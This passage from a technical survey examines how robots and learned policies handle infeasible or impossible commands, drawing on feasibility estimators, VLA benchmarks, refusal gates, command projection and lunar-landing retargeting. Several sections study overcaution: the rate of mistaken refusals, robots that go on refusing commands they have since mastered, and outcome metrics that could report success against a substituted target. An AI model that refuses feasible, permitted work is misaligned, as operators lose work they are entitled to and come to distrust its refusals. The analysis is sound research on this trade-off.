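The complete ProQ system reached 92% and 99% of its goals in the largest maze, depending on the dataset, while the best earlier method reached 68% and 50%. In a maze with portals that move the agent at random, it scored 43% and 35%, slightly below the best competing method. These tests provide little evidence about rejection, because most of the goals were clearly reachable and ProQ does not pass the user's goal through its classifier. However, ProQ ignores links longer than a set limit, so a goal far from every waypoint would have no route to it, and a designer could reject the goal for that reason.

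### Learning from failed attempts

The agent in *MAGELLAN* collects negative examples by attempting goals and failing. The agent is a small language model in the Little-Zoo text environment, where 80% of the goals in the experiments are impossible. A second copy of the model reads the goal and the list of objects in the scene, and a small added network turns that copy's output into a probability of success. Training fits this probability to the outcomes (success or failure) of the 5,000 most recent episodes.

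A goal in Little-Zoo can be impossible because the object is absent, because it is something that cannot grow, such as a desk, or, in the hardest cases, because an ingredient is missing several steps back. For example, growing a coyote requires a grown herbivore, which requires a grown plant, which requires a seed and water. After training, the network's internal features grouped impossible goals by why they were impossible, although nobody had labelled the reasons.

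The average gap between predicted and actual success rates on goals the agent had not practised was 0.01 for picking up an object, 0.05 for growing a plant, 0.08 for a herbivore and 0.30 for a carnivore. The researchers give no such figure for impossible goals. Some carnivore goals ended up among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not yet mastered them. A failed episode looks the same in the data whether the goal is impossible or the agent lacks the skill.

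This matters less for the system's own purpose, which is to choose goals to practise. It favours goals whose predicted success has recently changed, which rules out both impossible and mastered goals. It also picks a fifth of its goals at random, so it continues to test goals it would otherwise exclude. Carnivore goals make up only 0.1% of the total, so random choice provides about 100 attempts at them in 500,000 episodes. A robot that simply refuses a command never attempts it, and may go on refusing it after acquiring the skill.

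| Estimator | Source of negative examples | Considers the current state | Likely confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Other episodes and the generator | Yes | Distant and impossible targets |
| Kobanda and colleagues | Points between and beyond recorded states | No | Unrecorded and unreachable places |
| *MAGELLAN* | Failed attempts | Yes, at the start of the episode | Unmastered and impossible goals |

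### How many refusals are mistaken

An estimator with a low error rate can still reject many feasible commands, because most commands are usually feasible. Suppose an operator issues 1,000 commands, of which 100 are infeasible, and the estimator rejects 90% of the infeasible commands and 10% of the feasible ones. It then rejects 90 of each, so half of its rejections are mistaken.

In general, if a share ρ of commands is infeasible, c is the share of those that the estimator catches and f is the share of feasible commands that it wrongly flags, the mistaken share of refusals is

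f·(1 − ρ) / (f·(1 − ρ) + c·ρ)

The table applies this formula with c = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Infeasible commands per 1,000 | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken share of refusals | Infeasible share of accepted commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 800 | 720 | 20 | 3% | 31% |

The last row has the same share of impossible goals as the Little-Zoo experiments. An estimator tested there would seem almost never to refuse wrongly, but the same estimator would be wrong in 11 of 12 refusals with a careful operator, as in the first row. Operators who see that many false alarms are likely to switch the filter off. For no more than one in ten refusals to be wrong when 100 of 1,000 commands are infeasible, the estimator could flag only about 1% of feasible commands.

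These counts treat every command as equally likely to cause an error. Mistaken refusals will probably cluster on unfamiliar commands, such as going to a place that the recorded data do not cover. An operator who repeats the command gets the same refusal, because the estimator makes the same error each time.

The threshold for rejection should depend on what each error costs. Let P be the estimated probability that the agent succeeds if it tries, A the cost of a failed attempt and B the cost of refusing a command that would have succeeded. Trying has an expected cost of (1 − P)·A, and refusing has an expected cost of P·B, so the system should refuse when

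P < A / (A + B)

If a failed attempt is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should refuse any goal with less than a 95% chance of success. If a needless refusal is 19 times as bad instead, the threshold falls to 5%. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and errors of 0.30 in those estimates, as on the carnivore goals, would make it unreliable near the threshold.

### What the agent does after a rejection

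The effect of rejecting a target also depends on what the agent does next. Dyna can skip an imagined update because no real action depends on it. A planner that has to act can draw another target. If 8% of the generator's proposals are infeasible, then with the error rates above the filter accepts 84% of proposals, and the planner needs about 1.2 draws per accepted target. Only about 1% of accepted targets are infeasible, but the planner may still favour them because they can be the ones it rates highest.

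If no proposal passes, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the planner generate more or that the agent explore at random. Random steps can lead the agent into lava even in a simulated grid, where they are acceptable, but they are not acceptable on a factory floor. Generating more proposals works only for targets that the system chose for itself, because a user who asked for a particular shelf doesn't want a different one.

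The simplest way to reject a user's command is to ignore it and continue with the previous one. That can be dangerous when the new command was meant to prevent an accident. Suppose a robot is running straight at 4 m/s on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and the operator commands a turn of 2 rad/s to avoid a wall. The turn needs a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², but the floor allows only 4.9 m/s², so the estimator correctly rejects the command, and if the robot continues with its old command, it runs into the wall.

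Holding still seems safer, and it often is for a robot arm with nothing in its grip. But a moving robot needs distance to stop. With friction coefficient μ and gravity of 9.8 m/s², the shortest stopping distance from speed v is

v² / (2·μ·9.8)

On the same floor, the stopping distance is 1.6 m at 4 m/s and 14.7 m at 12 m/s, so "stand still now" is itself an infeasible command. If the robot is already turning, the turn uses part of the available friction. At 4 m/s and 1 rad/s, the turn requires 4 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which initially leaves only 2.8 m/s² for braking.

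Cutting the power is worse for a robot that has to balance. If a two-legged robot has its centre of mass 0.9 m above its ankles, and the ankles go limp while it leans by 2°, the lean grows to about 20° in 0.9 seconds. Freezing the joints mid-stride can also tip the robot over, because the next foot never lands. A safe stop therefore requires a policy that has learned to slow down and balance, and motors that keep working throughout.

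Another option is to return to a known safe state, such as a charging station or a crouch with all four feet on the ground. The safe state may also be unreachable, so the system should first check whether it can get there from the current state, preferably with an estimate that also covers failures on the way, such as the reach-avoid value. The system can also reject any command that would take the robot too far from a safe state, so that one is always within reach.

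Asking the user is the only response that can reveal what they wanted. It can also expose a mistaken refusal, because the user may know that the route is clear. But a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 10 m if the user takes five seconds to answer, so it needs a safe way to slow down or wait before it asks. If half of its refusals are mistaken, half of its questions will interrupt the user unnecessarily.

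## Impossible instructions given to robots in words

The estimator of Zhao and colleagues needs a test of whether a state satisfies the target. An instruction in ordinary language, such as "paint the cabinet red", provides no numerical range or other test that a program could check. Robots increasingly receive such instructions through vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks that take camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and return motor actions. Most VLAs are built on networks that have already learned to relate pictures to text.

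### Imitation instead of reward

Developers train most VLAs by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions by maximising

log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ | oₜ, ℓ)

where oₜ is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, and the n actions form a chunk that the robot carries out in whole or in part before it calls the network again. Goal-conditioned supervised learning has the same objective with a numerical goal in place of ℓ.

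In reinforcement learning with a numerical goal, a distance-based reward can still rank the responses to an unreachable target. Imitation learning has no reward, so the designer has to decide how the robot should respond to an impossible instruction such as "eat the cheese" and then supply examples of that response. Instructions in words also lack the natural measure of closeness that numerical goals have, since changing one word can turn a routine task into an impossible one.

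The problem has the same cause in both cases. Hindsight relabelling supplies only goals that the agent reached, and demonstrations supply only instructions that somebody carried out. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that every demonstration starts with a task and ends when the task is done, and that some developers delete the steps where the robot stands still. This leaves no example of holding still in the training data, yet the network returns a chunk of actions for any input.

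### Six policies in one simulated kitchen

Jang and colleagues tested what VLAs do when the instruction is missing, meaningless or impossible. They used LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm can perform ten tasks with the same objects, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. They tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained networks): two of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, one public and one they trained further, and one each of π0.5, SmolVLA, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM. Fast-WAM also predicts future video.

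Each checkpoint ran from the same 200 starting states under every instruction it received, so only the words differed between conditions. After each step, the program checked whether the goal of any of the ten tasks was met, not just the one for that starting state. A run counted as a non-start only if the arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task in 300 steps.

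| Checkpoint | Instructed task completed | Some task completed, empty instruction | Some task completed, "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, public | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, trained further | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% |

Every checkpoint started moving in every run under all of these instructions. Without an instruction, SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but the first thing it touched was the stove in 198 of 200 runs. The usual success rate would miss most of this activity. For example, with an empty instruction, the further-trained GR00T completed the task belonging to the starting state in only 6.5% of runs, which could be mistaken for inactivity.

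Jang and colleagues tested impossible actions only on the two GR00T checkpoints. The six sentences included "eat the cream cheese", "cut the cream cheese in half" and "throw the bowl at the wall". The robot moved in all 400 runs. The further-trained version completed one of the ten kitchen tasks in 61.0% of its runs. The public version did so in 73.0%, far above its 43.5% under an empty instruction. Only the further-trained version, out of all six checkpoints, was given sentences naming objects that were not in the kitchen, such as a refrigerator. It again moved in every run and completed a task in 63.5% of them.

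These results come from one simulated kitchen, and the two GR00T checkpoints share a design. The 400 runs use only six sentences, and "impossible" does not mean the same thing in every case. No robot arm can eat cheese, but one could learn to throw a bowl, so the instruction to throw a bowl may be infeasible only for the policy in use. None of the ten tasks was hazardous, and Jang and colleagues did not measure harm.

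### Why the action looks competent

An unreachable numerical command can push a motor to its limit, but the GR00T checkpoints responded to an impossible sentence by properly carrying out a different task. This is because the words mainly select among movements that the network has already learned. The instruction determined which task the robot performed. When Jang and colleagues gave the checkpoints the instruction for another of the ten tasks, the checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs, compared with 3.0% and 5.0% from the same starting states with an empty instruction.

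Without a usable instruction, different checkpoints tend to perform different tasks. From the same 200 starting states, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate 119 times, while the public GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The two GR00T checkpoints also differed in which task they performed when given an impossible instruction, and Jang and colleagues do not establish why.

In some training sets, the instructions hardly matter even for valid tasks, because each scene appears with only one instruction. A network that ignores the instruction can then imitate the data as well as one that uses it. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that followed nearly the same path when a string of random letters replaced its instruction.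 When the bottle it had to pick up was missing, the policy closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

A robot that fails a task has not necessarily declined it. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) made 1,413 edits to valid instructions so that they contradicted themselves, the scene or the objects' physical properties. They ran eight VLAs on each edited instruction and its valid original, from the same starting states. When the edit made the action physically infeasible, the models still completed the original task in 16.5% to 68.0% of runs, or 47% on average.

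Hou and colleagues looked at runs, across all types of conflict, in which a model failed under the edited instruction but succeeded under the valid one. They measured how much closer the gripper got to the object in the failed run, as a percentage of how much closer it got in the valid run. If it got 30 cm closer in the valid run and 21 cm closer in the failed one, the result is 70%. The eight models averaged between 59% and 74%, while the size of their actions fell by only 13% to 37%. Many failures were therefore interrupted attempts at the original task, which they call Failed Persistence. Their measure of action size counts any increase as zero, so it could miss extreme actions, but the gripper's early path usually stayed close to the normal one.

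### Three attempts to stop the robot from starting

Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, but no checkpoint ever stayed still. The added sentence changed which task most of them performed, and it cut SmolVLA's success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. Hou and colleagues got a similar result when they told models to check the task's premises first. With π0-FAST, completion of the original task fell by 20.8 percentage points under conflicting instructions and by 38.8 points under valid ones.

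The second method is a gate that decides before the first movement. It asks the policy for two action chunks from the same image and the same random seed, one for the given instruction ℓ and one for an empty instruction ∅. It then computes the average difference over the n steps of the chunk:

d = (1/n) Σₖ ‖ (aₖ(ℓ) − aₖ(∅)) / σ ‖

Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each action component, puts all components on the same scale. If d is below a threshold τ, the words have barely changed the action, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole run. Jang and colleagues set τ so that 95% of the differences caused by random noise alone fall below it. For the further-trained GR00T, τ was 1.18. The median d was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for valid instructions, so the gate separated the two kinds of instruction well.

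On five of the six checkpoints, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of runs with empty, neutral or nonsense input, and it wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid instructions. On π0.5 it wrongly blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of runs with the nonsense string "xxx". The tasks it often blocked included the one π0.5 performs most without an instruction. This fits the gate's design, since asking for the default task changes the action very little.

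Jang and colleagues did not test the gate on impossible instructions, and there is little reason to expect it to reject them. It detects whether the words change the first action, so "eat the cream cheese" will pass if the instruction sends the arm towards the cheese. The gate also cannot be used later in the task. By step 75, 94.6% of the differences between valid instructions fell below the threshold, so the gate would stop robots that were doing what the user had asked.

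For the third method, they trained GR00T further, replacing 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and pairing these with the action of holding still. The policies from three training runs completed no task in 1,800 test runs with such inputs, and success on valid instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. However, the arm often drifted more than 5 cm, and the rate of non-starts ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the training run and the input. The policies had learned to recognise text that does not look like a task, but when an instruction named an absent object, all three moved every time and completed a task in 66% to 70% of runs, no better than without this training.

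### Training on impossible instructions

The holding-still examples contained no impossible tasks. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), directly on instructions with false premises. IVA writes a reply before it moves. If the instruction names a plausible object that is absent, such as a bottle where there is only a drawer, IVA writes that the object is absent and adds a question about whether the user meant the drawer. If the instruction is absurd, such as opening an elephant, IVA writes a refusal and stops. About 20% of the training episodes contained absurd requests, and about 65% contained requests involving plausible but absent objects in a tenth of their steps.

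On nine simulated tasks, IVA detected every plausible error. It also detected every absurd request on seven of the tasks and 80% of them on the other two. LLARVA, the model IVA builds on, detected none, but it had never learned to refuse. One version of the abstract reports a 97.56% improvement in detection and another reports 58.89%, so the results for individual tasks are a better guide.

IVA did not perform measurably worse than LLARVA on valid tasks. It completed 42.7% of them and LLARVA completed 38.7%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. IVA did better on five tasks and worse on three, and neither model ever closed a jar. Hsieh and colleagues do not report how often IVA refused a valid instruction. IVA failed 57% of valid tasks, and mistaken refusals could account for anywhere from none to all of those failures. Without the rate of mistaken refusals, an operator can't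 tell how many refusals to trust.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, cover a wider range of defects, including unsafe requests and motions that the arm's joints cannot perform. They paired recorded scenes with altered instructions that no longer fitted, for example asking for an orange block where there was only a blue one. They trained a language model, given both the scene and the instruction, to output either an "act" signal, which passes the task to a separate action policy, or a "reject" signal, which stops that policy. They compared this system with one in which GPT-4o, a separate general-purpose model, judges each instruction and passes the acceptable ones to the same type of action policy.

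In the main test, the robot receives a defective instruction, then five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The score is the average number of valid tasks completed in a row, so it reflects how much the defective instruction disrupts later tasks, but not whether the robot refused it. RationalVLA scored 2.26 and the GPT-4o system 1.30. This gap may not come entirely from building refusal into the policy, because RationalVLA also scored higher on unfamiliar wording when there was no defective instruction.

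| System | Valid tasks only | After a defective instruction | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 | 62% |
| Action policy behind GPT-4o | 1.42 | 1.30 | 92% |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 | 91% |

The outside gate limited the damage from defective instructions about as well as the trained refusal did, and this was also true in tests on a real arm. With unfamiliar wording alone, RationalVLA completed 85.0% of sequences and the GPT-4o system 16.7%. When the sequences began with a defective instruction, the rates fell to 80.0% and 8.3%. On standard tasks with familiar wording, RationalVLA scored 3.53 against 3.35 for the action policy alone, so learning to reject instructions did not make it worse at them.

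Refusal is harder when one image is not enough to tell whether the command is feasible. A robot sent to find a plate has to search the kitchen before it can report that there is none. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies such searches and warns that simply adding a "not found" action can make the agent give up too early.

### Whether the guarantee must come from outside

Jang and colleagues argue that a robot without a valid instruction is only as safe as the source of its commands, and that for spoken or generated commands the guarantee "must come from outside the policy". Their results support this for the policies they tested, none of which had learned to refuse impossible tasks. Their fine-tuning never included an impossible task, so the results do not rule out teaching refusal through training. IVA and RationalVLA did learn from such examples. Jang and colleagues themselves want the acting model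 to decide explicitly, on every input, whether to start.

Training a robot to refuse impossible instructions is still far from guaranteeing that it will. Hsieh and colleagues tested IVA only in simulation, on the kinds of false premise it had trained on. Jang and colleagues ran the same training recipe three times and got very different non-start rates, so a good result for one trained copy may not hold for the next.

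An outside check must also judge whether this robot can do this task in this scene. The simplest check only blocks movement when there is no command, so it lets every impossible instruction through. A language-model planner is not necessarily better. Jang and colleagues cite work by Yeke and colleagues in which such planners accepted instructions with false premises, although a warning in the prompt made them decline more often. Force limits and stall detectors help against a saturated motor, but they will not react to a robot that is smoothly putting a bowl on a plate when the user requested something else. To catch that, a monitor would have to compare the task under way with the one requested.

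A designer can use both kinds of check. Suppose a trained refusal misses 5% of impossible instructions and an outside gate misses 10%. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% of impossible instructions would pass both. But both may rely on similar image-and-text networks, and if they misread the same scenes, up to 5% would pass. Using both also increases mistaken refusals. If each check wrongly refuses 3% of valid instructions, the robot may refuse almost 6% of them.

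## Clipping and projecting a command onto what is feasible

If a command is numerical, a program can replace an infeasible speed, position or landing site with a nearby feasible one, so the policy never has to extrapolate from the original numbers. The user then gets something other than what they asked for, and the rule for choosing the substitute determines how the result differs from the request.

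### Clipping each component

Clipping treats each component of a command separately. If the permitted range of component i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ and g* is the original command, the clipped command is

gᵢ = min( max(g*ᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ )

Capping a requested return is the case with a single component.

A small delivery vehicle has a forward speed v of up to 3 m/s and a turn rate ω of up to 2 rad/s. It carries a tall load that tips over if the sideways acceleration, v·ω, exceeds 2 m/s². Clipping changes the command (v, ω) = (5, 0.5) to (3, 0.5), which is safe. But it leaves the command (3, 2) unchanged because each number is within its own range, even though the resulting sideways acceleration would be 6 m/s², three times the limit.

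The designer could shrink the ranges, for example to 2 m/s and 1 rad/s, so that every combination is safe. The vehicle could then no longer drive straight ahead at 3 m/s or turn on the spot at 2 rad/s, although neither would tip the load. If we plot speed against turn rate, the feasible region has an area of about 4.2, and any rectangle that just touches the limit has an area of 2. Clipping to a safe rectangle therefore excludes more than half of the feasible region.

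### Projection and the choice of distance

Projection uses the actual shape of the feasible set. If F(s) is the set of feasible commands in state s, the projected command is

g' = argmin d(g, g*) over all g in F(s)

where d measures distance. A feasible command stays as it is. When the feasible set is a rectangle and d is the straight-line distance, projection gives the same result as clipping.

For the vehicle, straight-line projection means minimising (v − 3)² + (ω − 2)² with v·ω at most 2. The solution lies on the limit, where ω = 2/v. Setting the derivative to zero gives v⁴ − 3v³ + 4v − 4 = 0, so v is about 2.64 and ω about 0.76. The vehicle keeps 88% of the requested speed but only 38% of the requested turn rate, so its turning radius, v/ω, grows from 1.5 m to about 3.5 m. If the operator requested the turn to avoid a shelf 3 m ahead, the vehicle now hits it.

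Scaling both parts of the command by the same factor λ keeps the radius unchanged. The limit requires 6λ² = 2, so λ is 0.577 and the command becomes about (1.73, 1.15). The vehicle follows the path the operator asked for but takes 1.73 times as long. The table also shows what happens if the program lowers only one of the two numbers.

| Rule | Speed (m/s) | Turn rate (rad/s) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Turning radius (m) |
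|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Straight-line projection | 2.64 | 0.76 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Scaling both parts | 1.73 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Keeping the speed | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Keeping the turn rate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Straight-line distance depends on the units. If the program measures the turn rate in degrees per second, a change of 1 rad/s counts as about 57. The nearest feasible command is then almost exactly 1 m/s and 2 rad/s, a slow, tight turn instead of a fast, wide one. Dividing each component by its maximum removes this dependence. For the command (3, 2), this happens to give the same answer as scaling both parts by the same factor, but it doesn't preserve the radius in general. It turns (3, 1) into about (2.84, 0.71), which widens the radius from 3 m to 4 m. The distance measure therefore determines which part of the request is preserved, even if the designer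 accepts the default without considering this effect.

The substitution also adds an error that the policy can't remove. Lee (2026), in *Density-Driven Optimal Control*, uses the projection formula for drones that share the task of covering an area. When a drone cannot reach its target in the time allowed, the program moves the target to the closest position that the drone can reach. If y is where the drone ends up, then

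‖y − g*‖ ≤ ‖y − g'‖ + ‖g' − g*‖

A perfect policy reduces the first term on the right to zero, but the second remains. A system that records only the distance to g' would report complete success while the vehicle in the example drove into the shelf.

Projection also requires deciding whether the feasible set includes every goal that some policy could reach, or only those that the policy in use can reach. A substitute in free space can still be harder for the policy in use to reach, as with the subgoals that Shi and Li moved onto the planned route.

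### Rescaling every command

Projection replaces many different commands with the same feasible one. Under the scaling rule, (3, 2), (2.7, 1.8) and (2.4, 1.6) all become (1.73, 1.15), so pushing a joystick further in that direction has no effect. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an invertible map, which gives every command in a fixed range its own feasible counterpart. The program picks one centre in the fixed range and another in the feasible set. It measures what fraction of the distance from the range's centre to its edge the command covers, then places the substitute the same fraction of the way from the feasible set's centre to its edge.

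With zero as both centres for the vehicle, the command (3, 2) is at the corner of the range, so it maps to the edge of the feasible set, (1.73, 1.15). The command (1.5, 1) is halfway to the corner, so it maps to half of that, (0.87, 0.58), even though it was already feasible, with a sideways acceleration of only 1.5 m/s². The map makes the whole joystick range useful, but an operator who asks for 1.5 m/s in this command gets only 0.87 m/s.

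This matters less in the system that Richter and colleagues built, where a reinforcement-learning policy sets targets for a simulated table-tennis robot. The policy trains with the map in place, so it doesn't have to learn where the feasible set ends. Their proof requires the feasible set to be convex, which means the straight line between any two feasible commands contains only feasible commands. The vehicle's set is not convex. The commands (1, 2) and (3, 0.67) are both feasible, but their midpoint is not, because it requires about 2.7 m/s². The map still works in this example because each line out from zero crosses the limit only once.

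### Governors and predictive control

Control engineers faced the same problem with conventional controllers, which also take a target, called the reference or setpoint. A reference governor is a filter between the operator and an existing controller. In its simplest form, it moves the reference it applied last, w, part of the way towards the new request g*:

w_new = w + κ·(g* − w), with κ between 0 and 1

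At each step the governor uses a model to predict what will happen if it holds w_new constant, and it picks the largest κ for which the predicted behavior stays within every limit. If no move is safe, κ is zero and the reference does not change.

Unlike a projection that considers only the final speed and turn rate, the governor can account for what happens on the way to the new reference. But its output depends on what the vehicle was doing before. Considering only the sideways limit, suppose the vehicle is driving at (2, 0.5) when the operator asks for (3, 2). The largest safe κ is about 0.26, which gives (2.26, 0.89). From (1, 1.5), the same request gives (1.28, 1.57). In both cases the reference then stays there, because any further move towards (3, 2) would break the limit. The same command therefore produces a turning radius of 2.5 m in the first case and 0.8 m in the second.

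At every step, a model predictive controller computes the sequence of actions that minimises an objective over a short horizon without breaking any limit, carries out the first action and then computes again. If the designer requires each plan to end exactly at the target, the optimiser has no solution when the target is impossible or too far away to reach within the horizon. One remedy is to add an artificial reference, gₐ, which the optimiser chooses together with the actions. The plan must end at gₐ, which must be feasible, and the objective penalises the distance between gₐ and the user's target g*. The optimiser thus projects the target and plans the route in a single calculation.

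For example, the cart from the earlier section has a top speed of 1 m/s and is commanded to go to 5 m, past a wall at 1 m. With a horizon of half a second, no plan can reach 5 m, but an artificial reference of 0.5 m gives the optimiser a feasible first plan. The reference then advances with the cart and stops at the wall.

A designer can also leave out the substitute and penalise the distance to the original target. Richter and colleagues cite a navigation system that does this, so that the optimiser still has a solution when the goal is unreachable. Pursuing the original target can even work better. Suppose the cart's controller minimises

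(s + u − g)² + u², with s + u ≤ 1

where u is now the distance moved in one step. With the substitute g = 1, the cart moves 0.5 m in the first step, then 0.25 m, and halves the remaining distance each time. With the original g = 5, it moves the full metre at once. It then stops, because the limit leaves u = 0 as the best choice.

Keeping the original target also helps when conditions change. Suppose a vehicle's motor can hold 3 m/s on level ground and the operator asks for 4 m/s. On a downhill stretch, a controller with the substitute target of 3 m/s brakes to hold that speed, while one with the original target lets the vehicle roll at 3.5 m/s, which is closer to the request. If 3 m/s were a safety limit rather than a motor limit, the optimiser would enforce it under either target.

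These benefits depend on an optimiser that enforces the limits. For a policy without one, such as the network that controlled the cart earlier, either the program has to replace the target before the policy receives it, or a later component has to limit the policy's actions.

### Moving a landing site

The Indian lunar lander Chandrayaan-3, which landed on 23 August 2023, carried software that could project its landing target onto what was feasible. *Real-Time Retargeting Using Controllability Boundary for Chandrayaan-3 Lunar Landing* (Kumar, Chakrabarti et al., 2026) describes this software. The lander's basic guidance is a formula rather than a neural network. It computes an acceleration, cubic in time, that should bring the craft to the target position at the target velocity. Like a goal-conditioned policy, it returns an action whether or not the craft can reach the target.

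The software covers a braking phase that normally begins 28.5 km from the site, at an altitude of 6.8 km and a horizontal speed of 336 m/s. The phase ends with the craft almost at rest, 800 m above the site. Before the mission, Kumar and colleagues simulated the guidance from many starting states and recorded whether the craft met its limits on thrust, tilt, speed and fuel. They then reduced each state to two numbers:

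s₁ = distance to the site / horizontal speed

s₂ = altitude / vertical speed

In the normal case these are about 85 and 115 seconds. A classifier drew a curve between the states where the guidance succeeded and those where it failed. A second optimisation shifted the curve just far enough to keep it strictly inside the successful region.

In flight, the computer checks whether the current state lies inside the curve. If it doesn't, the computer changes s₁ until the state is on the curve and leaves s₂ alone. The software can change the distance to the site by picking another site, but the craft's current altitude and speed are fixed. The calculation only requires solving one quadratic equation, so it suits a slow onboard computer.

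In one simulation, the craft began the phase only 26.0 km from the site, at an altitude of 5.3 km and a horizontal speed of 344 m/s. Braking steadily over that distance requires a deceleration of 2.3 m/s². Full thrust provides about 3.0 m/s² at first, but some of it must counter the Moon's gravity. With the original target, the thrust stayed at its limit throughout, and the craft missed its required final altitude and vertical speed. When the retargeting software moved the site by 3.027 km, the craft met every requirement. The new site was presumably further along the path, which would lower the steady deceleration to 2.0 m/s², about the same as in the normal case.

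Kumar and colleagues state that any target on the curve is certain to work, but this depends on the simulated states being representative. To allow for large errors, they varied the initial distance in the simulations by up to 3 km, though they expected it to vary by no more than 0.75 km. The real descent stayed well within the predicted range. They do not report that the lander had to change its target in this phase, so the flight is not evidence that a projected target works in practice.

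A site within reach may still be unsafe to land on. The mission handled this separately, using a camera to look for a hazard-free spot while the lander hovered at 150 m.

### Correcting a robot's internal commands

Many robots pass commands between layers of software, and a program can project those internal commands without changing the user's request. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (Paredes and Hereid, 2026) does this in a simulation of the two-legged robot Digit. The user commands a walking velocity, and a learned policy chooses where the swinging foot should land. A filter replaces that position with the nearest one that meets the safety conditions, and a conventional controller then moves the joints.

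To evaluate a foot position, the filter predicts the robot's state at the next footfall with a simplified model that treats the robot as an inverted pendulum. One condition keeps the feet at least 8 cm apart sideways, so that the legs don't collide. If B is the margin above the minimum at step k, the filter requires

B(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)·B(k)

with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.3, a margin of 10 cm can shrink to no less than 7 cm in one step. The robot therefore approaches the limit gradually instead of reaching it in a single stride.

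Paredes and Hereid trained a second policy with a penalty for foot positions that the model predicted to be unsafe. They tested both policies at commanded speeds of up to 1.2 m/s while repeatedly pushing the robot with 300 N forwards and 300 N sideways. Their violation score is the total amount by which steps fell short of 8 cm, scaled so that the worst result is 1.

| Training | Without the filter | With the filter |
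|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary reward and safety penalty | 0.13 | 0 |

The safety penalty alone reduced violations more than the filter alone. The policy trained without the penalty had learned to place its feet close to the 8 cm limit, and the joint controller did not place them exactly where the filter specified, so small errors still caused violations. Combining the penalty and the filter eliminated violations, but the robot's sideways speed swung more widely and took longer to settle. These results come from a single simulated trial on flat ground, so they are better evidence of how the two methods interact than of how often either would fail.

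*IntentReact* (Jiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) projects waypoints onto free space in a navigation task where an agent moves like a wheeled robot through simulated buildings. A network predicts a nearby waypoint from the objects in view, and a program checks the waypoint against a local map of free space. If the waypoint lies in an obstacle, the program moves it to the nearest free place along the same direction or to a free place close by.

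Projection alone raised the number of successful episodes from 69 to 81 out of 108 (63.9% to 75.0%). Giving the network the rough direction of the route, instead of projecting, raised the success rate to 72.2%, and doing both raised it to 81.5%. The direction signal improved a measure of progress towards the goal more than projection did, which makes sense because a projected waypoint is free of obstacles but may still lead the wrong way.

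These tests gave the robot perfect information about objects, distances and its own position. With learned networks for recognising and matching objects, the full system's success rate fell to 64.8%. The experiment does not measure how much of that drop came from projection.

### Weighing feasibility against the request

*Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (EPO; Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats feasibility as a probability, rather than as a yes-or-no matter as projection does, and weighs it against closeness to the request. EPO controls a humanoid robot that has several goal-conditioned policies. Some are more precise, and others make the robot harder to knock over. Each command consists of 16 numbers that specify the robot's velocity, the height of its torso, and the positions and angles of its hands.

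For each policy and each goal z that EPO could give it, learned models estimate two probabilities. F is the probability that the robot avoids a fall or another failure for one second. C is the probability that the outcome lies within a set tolerance of the original target, provided the robot does not fail. EPO looks for the policy and goal with the highest product F·C, or equivalently the lowest energy:

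E = −log F − log C

Suppose passing on the original target unchanged gives F = 0.6 and C = 0.9, for a product of 0.54. A slightly slower goal with F = 0.95 and C = 0.7 has a product of 0.67, so EPO ranks it higher. C is measured against the original target, so choosing a substitute further from the request lowers C.

However, EPO adjusts a goal only if F is at least 0.9 for the unadjusted goal. If F stays below 0.9 for several control steps under the current policy, EPO switches to another policy. It therefore handles infeasibility mainly by changing the policy, which can help only if one of the others can meet the command or at least keep the robot upright.

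Ye and colleagues removed parts of a two-policy version of EPO and measured how often the simulated robot survived a sudden push.

| Version | Survival while walking | Survival while standing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Without adjusting goals | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Without the feasibility threshold | 82.8% | 65.6% |
| Without the threshold or F in the energy | 78.9% | 58.6% |

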